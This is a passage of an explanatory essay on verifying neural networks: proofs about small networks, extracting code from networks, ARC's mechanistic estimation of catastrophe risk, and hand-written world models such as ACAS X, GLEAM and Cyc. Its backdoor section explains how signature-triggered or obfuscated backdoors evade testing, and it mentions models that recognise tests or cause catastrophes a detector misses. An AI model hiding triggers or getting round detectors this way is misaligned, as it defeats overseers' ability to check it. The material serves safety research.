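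This is harder than it sounds. Suppose four 32 × 32 matrices each contain a part that nobody can explain, made up of entries of +0.1 and −0.1 in no particular pattern. Each entry in the product of these parts is a sum of 32,768 terms, each of size 0.0001. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.02. A proof that does not multiply the matrices out cannot use this cancellation and has to assume that all the terms have the same sign, which gives a bound of 3.3. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 1.2, so an error of 0.02 would be harmless, but one of 3.3 could make the head attend more to 51 than to 52. Each additional matrix widens the gap between the typical case and the worst case by another factor of 5.7.

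Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up, in which case more interpretation would not help. When they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. Cruder bounds on the remainder had similar effects elsewhere. Applying a standard bound to the direct path reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, or about 57 sequences out of nearly 17 million.

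Multiplying the matrices out removes the problem in this network, and Gross told Filan that doing so would be practical even in a large one. But large networks have operations such as ReLU between the matrices. Each combination of neurons being on or off gives a different product, and checking every combination can take as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross described a project to fine-tune networks until the useless noise is small enough to prove things about them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists this work, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, as forthcoming, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Fine-tuning could not remove all the noise, because in a network with many abilities, some of what acts as noise in one circuit is the useful output of another. Interference between features in language models is of this kind. Gross suggests rearranging such a network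 to keep its features from interfering systematically, rather than only on average as they do now. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set means checking every pair. If the directions followed a rule, one argument about the rule could cover all the pairs. A less demanding alternative is to estimate the typical case instead of proving something about the worst one.

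### Proofs for networks with ReLU layers

The networks that pick the largest number have no ReLUs, which Gross considers the hardest parts of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) shows how to handle them in networks that do clock arithmetic. The neurons work like the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an approximation, so nobody has to consider which neurons are on or off for each input. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the size of the network.

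Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). The input is two ways of rearranging five objects, and the output is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues found a structure that two earlier teams had missed in their different explanations of these networks. The network represents each rearrangement by how it shuffles a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. In an ideal version of this algorithm, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer. An ideal network that gets one input right therefore gets them all right, so a single run is enough to check it.

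Trained networks only approximate the ideal, so the proof program builds the ideal version from a list of neuron labels. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the ideal version and bounds how much the trained network's scores can differ. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the trained network must also be right. The program counts only pairs that pass this test.

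Across 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage would be larger for more objects, since the program's computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements and brute force's grows with the cube. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but 0% for about half. When the researchers investigated the failed proofs, they found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two identifiable ways. For the other 55, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

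A program based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network. The explanation's proponents had changed parts of a network and seen effects that seemed to support it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which the explanation cannot be true, the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore much better evidence for an explanation than such experiments. A poor bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the proof's author may have assumed the worst case more often than necessary.

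So far, people have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the key bottleneck for larger models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all the layers at once, so its features give a rough account of the whole network. Gross plans to calculate how well the network would do if that account were exact, and then bound the error. To avoid bounding the error separately for every input, the proof would bound it for each feature and measure how strongly each pair of features interferes. Each pair would need its own pass through the network. A thousand features make about 500,000 pairs, and 16 million features, the number in the autoencoder OpenAI trained on GPT-4, make about 128 trillion. The 2026 work studies these interactions but has yet to turn its analysis of at least one attention circuit into a formal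 proof. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models with noise from superposition.

### Converting a network into code

The noise matters only if the network stays in use. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, an automatic method intended to replace small recurrent networks with Python programs. Recurrent networks read a list one item at a time, as ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number do.

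MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the network by changing weights in ways that preserve its function, such as rescaling, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it records the neurons' values on many inputs and looks for a regular pattern. If a neuron takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. This reduces the network to a table that gives the next state for every state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table and puts that formula into a loop.

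In a network that adds two binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. The resulting program updates them with these two lines, where `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The first line outputs 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the second carries a 1 if at least two are. This is the carrying method children learn at school, and MIPS recovered it without using any code written by people.

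MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded every task their networks failed to learn, so extraction worked only about half the time even for tiny networks with perfect test scores. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 by writing programs from examples. It missed 13 of the tasks MIPS solved, but language models have since become far better programmers. MIPS failed on some tasks that look easy, such as finding the largest number so far. In some networks, noise had put a few wrong entries into the table, so no short formula fitted it. Other networks stored information in continuously varying numbers, which the method cannot convert into whole numbers.

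Three of the successes are small world models. One network learned to predict the position of a falling object from the forces applied to it. The program that MIPS extracted keeps two numbers, `a`, which starts at 72, and `b`, which starts at 513:

```
next_a = a-x+1
next_b = -a+b+x+71
```

The program outputs `b - 513`. A little algebra shows that this is the position and that `72 - a` is the velocity, which increases at each step by the applied force `x` minus 1 for gravity. The program is exact and short, but a reader who did not know the task would have to work out what its variables refer to.

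Later researchers have extended extraction to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. The result is often a short, readable program when the network also works on longer inputs than it saw in training. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a variant called the Discrete Transformer. Success in its tests depended on whether the network had the parts the algorithm needed. With one layer and one attention head, all three training runs gave a 22-line program for adding the last two numbers, but none gave a valid program for the motion of a spring. All three runs with two heads gave a 28-line program for the spring.

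*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) is more ambitious because it works on state-of-the-art language models. A language model proposes programs that imitate an attention head, and the researchers keep the one that fits best. They replaced a substantial fraction of the heads with code, and the model's behaviour changed little. This is impressive as a description of the heads, but the researchers measured the change on sample texts, which gives no bound on how much behaviour could change on other inputs.

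AI systems can now also read some networks directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra then each translated the network into Python from its weights and the rules of the game, without running it. Both found that it ignores the bricks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network, produced a program that matches Astra's network in every game state. These translations are exact, but the network was easy to read. Astra had set only about one weight in twenty, and some of its weights were as large as 1,000, so its decision units always switch fully on or off. A Breakout network trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI systems can translate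 trained networks.

### What has to be shown before the program replaces the network

If the program replaces the network, a guarantee requires a proof that the program meets its specification, but not that it matches the network. An exact match may even be undesirable, since a correct program for converting yards to feet would differ from the yards network on negative lengths. How often the two agree still affects how useful the program is, and ordinary tests can measure that.

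Michaud and colleagues proved this kind of result for their binary adder. They manually rewrote the program in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier, and added an invariant stating what the carry bit means at each step. Dafny then confirmed that the output equals the true sum for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. A computer could have tried all of these pairs, since there are only about a million, but an argument based on an invariant can extend to numbers of any length. The proof covers only the Dafny version, so anyone who runs the Python version also has to trust the translation.

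The proof was possible because addition is defined independently of the network. Without an independent specification, the program can be judged only by whether it agrees with the network, and testers can check this only on samples. A specification also has to cover whatever the extraction might lose. Suppose a network has learned from data that the water tank gains 0.005 units per step from a leak. MIPS could round this to zero, because it is within 0.01 of a whole number. The program would look cleaner, and a proof based on the equation without the leak would pass, but after 1,000 steps the tank would hold 5 units more than predicted, which is half its capacity.

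Replacing only part of a network with code makes a bound necessary again. If programmers replace some of a language model's attention heads with code, they can prove things about the code, but the rest of the model is still an uninterpreted network. To carry a guarantee over from the original model, they would have to bound the difference between each program and the head it replaced, then bound how that difference spreads through the later layers, where structureless noise would again be a problem.

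## Estimating the chance of failure from the weights

A proof about a network must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained. When the unexplained part is structureless noise, this can turn a typical error of 0.02 into a bound of 3.3. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for a good estimate instead of a proof. Its methods treat unexplained terms as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, so they would put that error at about 0.02. This estimate is not a sound bound, because the terms may be related in a way no one has found.

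The Alignment Research Center (ARC) most wants to estimate the chance that a model does something catastrophic. Its paper *Competing with sampling* describes a detector, perhaps built from several language models, that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would estimate how often the detector fires and train the model to lower that rate. Running the model on random inputs is too slow a way to estimate the rate if the detector almost never fires. But suppose it fires only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying those chances gives a one-in-$10^{18}$ chance that the detector fires. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, compared with about $10^{18}$ to see all three at once.

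The conditions may not be independent, just as fog can blind two sensors at once, so estimating the risk requires an explanation of how the model works. ARC thinks the explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, so an algorithm would read it instead of a person. If the plan worked, developers could estimate the risk from a network that no person understands.

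### Sample averages and mechanistic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The term has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, gives the example of estimating how many whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score.

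Suppose we check 100 numbers and find that 60 are even, so their scores add up to 20. If we use a sample average, we assume the other billion are similar and estimate 20/100, or 0.2. For a mechanistic estimate, we presume that even and odd are equally likely and that the scores are independent, so we count each unchecked score as 0 and get $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. If that presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, because a billion random signs nearly cancel. The mechanistic estimate is then typically off by about 0.00003, and a sample average would need about a billion checks to be as accurate.

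Mathematicians can prove that even and odd are about equally common. ARC says the other half of the presumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to use it without a proof. ARC argues that if such a presumption fails, someone could state the reason and the estimator could account for it.

Without that reason, a mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of $2^n$ possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The mechanistic estimate of the average is $100/2^n$, which is almost 0, while most people would reasonably guess 1. The estimate rises to 1 only when the estimator is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This strictness is useful when a model may recognise tests, because a thousand good answers change the estimate only for those thousand inputs.

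When a simple argument fails this badly, giving a tiny probability to something that actually happens, ARC expects there to be a structural reason. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a reversible circuit on five bits rearranges the 32 possible inputs. If it behaved like a random rearrangement, the chance that it would leave every input where it was would be 1 in 32!, or about 1 in $10^{35}$. Anyone who found a random-looking circuit that left every input in place would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. The principle is a conjecture, and ARC concedes that it doesn't fully understand what to do with a reason once someone points it out.

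### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimators, like its explanations of the AlgZoo networks, against random sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is the part of the input to average over and $c$, the context, is the rest. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$, such that

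$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\bigr]$$

for every tolerance $\varepsilon$. Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\mathrm{Var}$ a variance. The estimator must be mechanistic and may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights. The right-hand side is the squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator gets the time of 10,000 runs and has to do as well as they would. The context prevents cheating, since otherwise the explanation could just state the average.

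Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its true average output is 0.49, but a simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. To compete with random sampling, a mechanistic estimator needs an explanation of where the difference comes from. For example, the circuit might ignore all but the first 10 bits and, by chance, output 1 on only 502 of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that identifies those 10 bits is enough, because the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases and compute the average exactly.

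With time for only 512 of those cases, the estimator has to assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. The improvement is modest, which is why the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to explain.

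In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) discuss a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators would always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that achieve this for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample leaves the original principle open.

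### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

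Take two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)$$

The weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing the negative values with zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}[h^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

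where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. At zero these are 0.399 and 0.5. The neuron's mean is therefore 0.399, its mean square is 0.5, and its variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. All of this is exact.

The approximation begins in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron, $h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2)$, has the same mean and variance as the first and is independent of it, and the output is $y = \max(0,\; h_1 - h_2)$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The distribution of $h_1 - h_2$ is far from Gaussian, since both neurons are off a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. A correction based on the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

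Two neurons are the worst case for this method. If the output neuron combined 128 independent pairs like this one, the distribution of their sum would be so close to a bell curve that the Gaussian estimate would be off by only about 0.04%. Cumulant propagation therefore suits wide networks, as long as their neurons are not too dependent on each other.

### Where the estimates beat sampling

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They used random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs. They proved that for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation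 functions, but they also tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order.

At that width and with the same amount of computation, their best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The method's error appears to grow as a power of the depth, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse.

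The most interesting result for safety is an estimate of how often a rare event occurs, namely an output neuron's input exceeding a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the researchers' method was off by less than 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would usually produce no such event. The method remained better than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer. A developer could use estimates like these to train a model to avoid a disaster that has never occurred in training.

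However, deeper networks have been a problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with help from a language model, describes one team's improved form of cumulant propagation. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times that of a carefully chosen set of sample inputs. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give the mechanistic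 methods a better chance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has estimators for problems other than neural networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random logic puzzles, intersections of random half-spaces, and the permanents of random matrices. Trained language models are harder. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that methods based on a model's internals did better than naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to cause the output and then corrects for that selection.

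### What ARC still needs

All the strong results are for random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights, and Hilton expects that to be much harder. In a random network, thousands of small effects mostly cancel, so the low-order cumulants capture most of the network's behavior. Training can align those effects, and then the higher cumulants may be too large to drop. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. ARC still cannot match sampling on its own 432-weight network from AlgZoo.

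This approach still lacks a way to recognise what a network has learned and write it down in a form an estimator can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. One idea is to describe the process that produced the weights. For example, a short program and a list of random numbers completely describe AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself. But that description is nearly useless for an estimate, because using it means repeating the whole training run. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

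Another gap is that nobody can write down the distribution of real inputs, such as what people will type into a chatbot. ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic methods only on the model. It reasons that gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the data that way unless someone has poisoned it.

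This can work very well if the general shape of the distribution is known. Suppose an input follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, and a failure occurs whenever the input exceeds 3. From 100 samples, an engineer can typically estimate the mean to within 0.1. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is 0.135%, and the engineer's estimate of it will usually fall between about 0.1% and 0.19%. Counting failures in the same samples would give zero about 87% of the time. But if extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the estimate will be too low, and the engineer probably won't detect the mistake from 100 samples.

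ARC also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to estimate. If it uses a detector built from language models, it would be estimating how often the detector fires, and a model more capable than the detector could learn to cause catastrophes that the detector misses. A better definition would distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. ARC's researcher considers this the most neglected part of the programme. A related project would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons, which might reveal tampering with cameras or other measurements. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a precise conjecture.

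### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a perfect theory of a model's structure might not help if the finished weights hide that structure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature, which could be hidden in the last digits of an image's pixel values, for instance. If it finds one, it does what the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor.

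Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker, even if they couldn't use it. So Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that someone with the weights and training data cannot detect. It works for certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

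Program obfuscation would extend the problem to any algorithm. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Christiano and colleagues, including several ARC researchers, used it in 2025 to study an attacker who can choose a network's function freely. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, summarises their result as showing that a defender facing such an attacker has no efficient general way to recognise the inputs that trigger a backdoor.

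A backdoor triggered by a valid signature would hardly change an average over random inputs, because a random input almost never contains such a signature. The danger comes from inputs that somebody chooses. ARC's plan includes a search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, but no efficient search would find the ones that trigger a well-hidden backdoor. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because it requires only that a suitable explanation exist. That explanation could contain the secret key, even though nobody could extract the key from the weights.

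ARC proposes recording structure while training creates it. In a version of the principle called "train and explain", a second algorithm receives the same random numbers as the training run and follows it step by step, building up the explanation. ARC conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training. The explanation would include each fact the model learned, so the estimated chance of catastrophe would still account for a plan that relied on chemistry unknown to people.

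The answer makes sense in principle, since following a program as it is written is much easier than decoding it after obfuscation. But a company that buys a finished network has no training run to watch. Even a company that watches training has to see where the random numbers come from, or the attack on random features would still work. The estimator also cannot always check the explanation it receives. If a training run tries many sets of weights and keeps one that happens to be dangerous, the second algorithm can report this but may have no short proof of it. A reader of the final estimate would therefore have to trust the recording process, and ARC has not yet built one for a fully trained network.

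### Does ordinary training hide what it learns?

These attacks need an attacker who writes the weights or rigs the random numbers. Gradient descent with untampered random numbers allows neither, and Kaneko proved a limit on what an attacker can do with the labels of training examples alone. Suppose 10,000 labelled examples are enough to train a model to follow a secret rule. Anyone else with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule too. So this kind of training cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

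Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor should fire if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under a hard rule resembling those used in cryptography, it should fire if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and a defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. On the hard rule, neither did better than guessing. The attacker's models got 82–87% of their training lists right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

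This is good evidence that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. It is much weaker evidence that someone could find a dangerous rule in the weights, because the defender in the theorem already has labelled examples of the trigger. A password of 20 random letters is easy to learn from examples that contain it, but someone without such examples faces about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possibilities.

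Another experiment measured how hard it is to get those examples from the model. The backdoor fired only when every string in a secret set appeared in the text, and the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. With one or two strings, the proposed triggers worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts used all 10,000 examples allowed without succeeding. None of these rules is cryptographic, so a trigger can be hard to find even when the rule behind it is easy to learn.

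Research on small networks also suggests that training does not usually obfuscate. Researchers have recovered working algorithms from networks that count brackets, compose permutations and pick the largest number, which would have been hopeless if the weights had been properly obfuscated. ARC's difficulty with 432 weights seems to come more from ordinary complexity than from obfuscation. Larger models could be different because they can learn far more complicated algorithms, and ARC expects that extracting everything a powerful model knows from its finished weights would be infeasible.

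Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover models that rely on outside programs. An AI agent with access to ordinary software could call a standard signature checker and act on the result, so its weights would not need to contain any cryptography. Developers would then have to control which programs the agent can reach.

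## Writing the world model by hand

People who write a world model by hand choose every variable and rule in it. The network that proposes actions can stay opaque, as it did behind the water tank's filter. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing the model by hand probably gives the best understanding of what a guarantee assumes and where it stops applying. Engineers have written such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have written them for epidemics and particle physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt people can write accurate enough models entirely by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

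### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and tells them to climb or descend. It looks up its advice in a table calculated in advance. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the table has 29,212,664 regions, which means at least half a trillion cases to check, and considers direct verification infeasible. Instead, researchers wrote a model of the two aircraft by hand and proved which situations are safe for each piece of advice. Advice given in one of those situations is safe in the model, regardless of how the table was calculated.

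*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem for one of these models in roughly this form:

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow \bigl[\bigl(((\mathit{advisory};\, ?L) \cup \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion}\bigr)^{*}\bigr]\ \mathit{nocol}$$

$L$ is the condition that the current advice will always keep the aircraft apart if the pilot follows it. In each round, the system either issues new advice that satisfies $L$ or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that what follows them holds for every possible run. So if the aircraft start in a safe situation, they never collide.

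The assumptions are specific enough to argue about. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, approaching each other at 1,000 feet per second, and ACAS X warns one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The ACAS X specification assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more, which is about 8 feet per second each second. In the slowest case allowed, the aircraft has climbed 100 feet 10.6 seconds after the warning. A near miss means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the warning has to come when the aircraft are at least 11,100 feet (about 2 miles) apart.

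A pilot who takes 8 seconds to react needs another 3,000 feet, and the theorem does not cover a pilot who ignores the advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. An older system had given both crews correct instructions, but one crew followed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite.

### A simulator made of parts

The Global Epidemic and Mobility model, GLEAM, is much larger. It simulates how a disease spreads around the world. Van den Broeck, Gioannini and colleagues (2011) made a version publicly available in *The GLEaMviz computational tool*. According to *Estimate of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 cases in Mexico*, GLEAM divides 220 countries into 3,362 areas, each centred on a major transport hub. One layer represents the population of each area, another represents the commuters and air passengers who travel between areas, and a third represents the disease.

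*Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading* describes how the program simulates an epidemic in one-day steps. In each step, one module moves the air passengers, another updates how many people are healthy, infected or recovered, and a third adds up the results. If 1,000 people in a city are infectious and each has a 25% chance of recovering that day, the program draws a random number of recoveries, typically between about 236 and 264.

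An airline analyst can check the passenger numbers without knowing anything about viruses, and an epidemiologist can change the disease in a text file without touching the code for flights. Where the builders lacked data, they had to write down what they used instead. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, which uses a recent version of GLEAM, explains that a "gravity law" fills in missing commuting data. This kind of law estimates the traffic between two places from their populations and the distance between them. Someone who knows that a closed border separates two nearby cities can point out that the estimate for them is too high.

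However, GLEAM produces forecasts, and a guarantee would also need bounds on the numbers people put into it. Suppose the evidence shows only that each infected person infects between 1.2 and 1.6 others. A single case then leads to between 6 and 110 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Everyone can see the assumption, but the resulting range may be too wide to support a decision.

### Whether the model has to be symbolic

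Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that engineers have to build a world model with symbolic AI or ordinary software, because no one can have a workable theory of a large neural network. Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but this shows nothing about the untested entries. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a simple theory of how it multiplies any two numbers, and tests confirm that theory. A theory of a neural network would be a list of billions of weights, and Worden thinks the only way to get a prediction from it is to run the network.

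Worden's claim goes too far. As with the water tank's predictor, passing every randomly chosen test puts an upper bound on the error rate, here about 2.5% with 95% confidence. Researchers have also used verification tools to prove general rules about trained networks that advise aircraft. The claim is more convincing for large language models, for which nobody has a theory of this kind.

The example also shows that writing a model as ordinary software isn't enough to make it trustworthy, since the multiplication table is ordinary software too. A calculator is trustworthy because a short argument covers all its cases. Physics helps because a few laws explain a great many observations and have fairly clear limits. Newton's mechanics, for instance, works at speeds far below that of light. Worden concedes that theories of human society have neither advantage.

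Johannes Mayer has proposed applying the same idea to a whole AI system. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Mayer asked why nobody seemed to be building AI that is transparent from the start. Mayer had talked to 20 to 40 people working on AI alignment, and none had suggested anything like it. The plan is to write the algorithms explicitly, in components small enough to understand, instead of using SGD to find weights that people must then interpret. Mayer compares this to QuickSort, a sorting program where a reader can see from the code that the output contains exactly the items in the input. One commenter replied that probably fewer than 5% of the software developers they had interviewed really understood QuickSort, including which lists make it slow.

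Both may be right, since it is easier to see that a sorting program keeps every item than to predict how long it will take. But a sorting program contains no facts about the world, and an AI system needs an enormous number of them.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, another post in which Mayer sets out the plan. A capable system has to know things like "tires are black". The plan would be impractical if programmers had to type in all such facts, so a learning algorithm would have to find them in unlabelled data. The result would be a giant data structure with entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". People would then have to interpret that data structure.

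Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the longest-running attempt to type the facts in. Lenat (1995) gives examples of facts that had to be entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias rarely mention such things because everyone already knows them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the Cyc team found rules by looking for places in ordinary text where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers can tell that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. A team member would make this knowledge as general as possible, for example "animals have heads", and then write it in formal logic. Generalising saved a great deal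 of work. Ten thousand kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, and Cyc would otherwise need a separate statement for each one, such as that no moose is a mouse. The team could replace these statements with one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is about 8 minutes of work and 7 dollars per rule, which is surprisingly little. But a reader who spent 10 seconds checking each rule would need about 40 working years.

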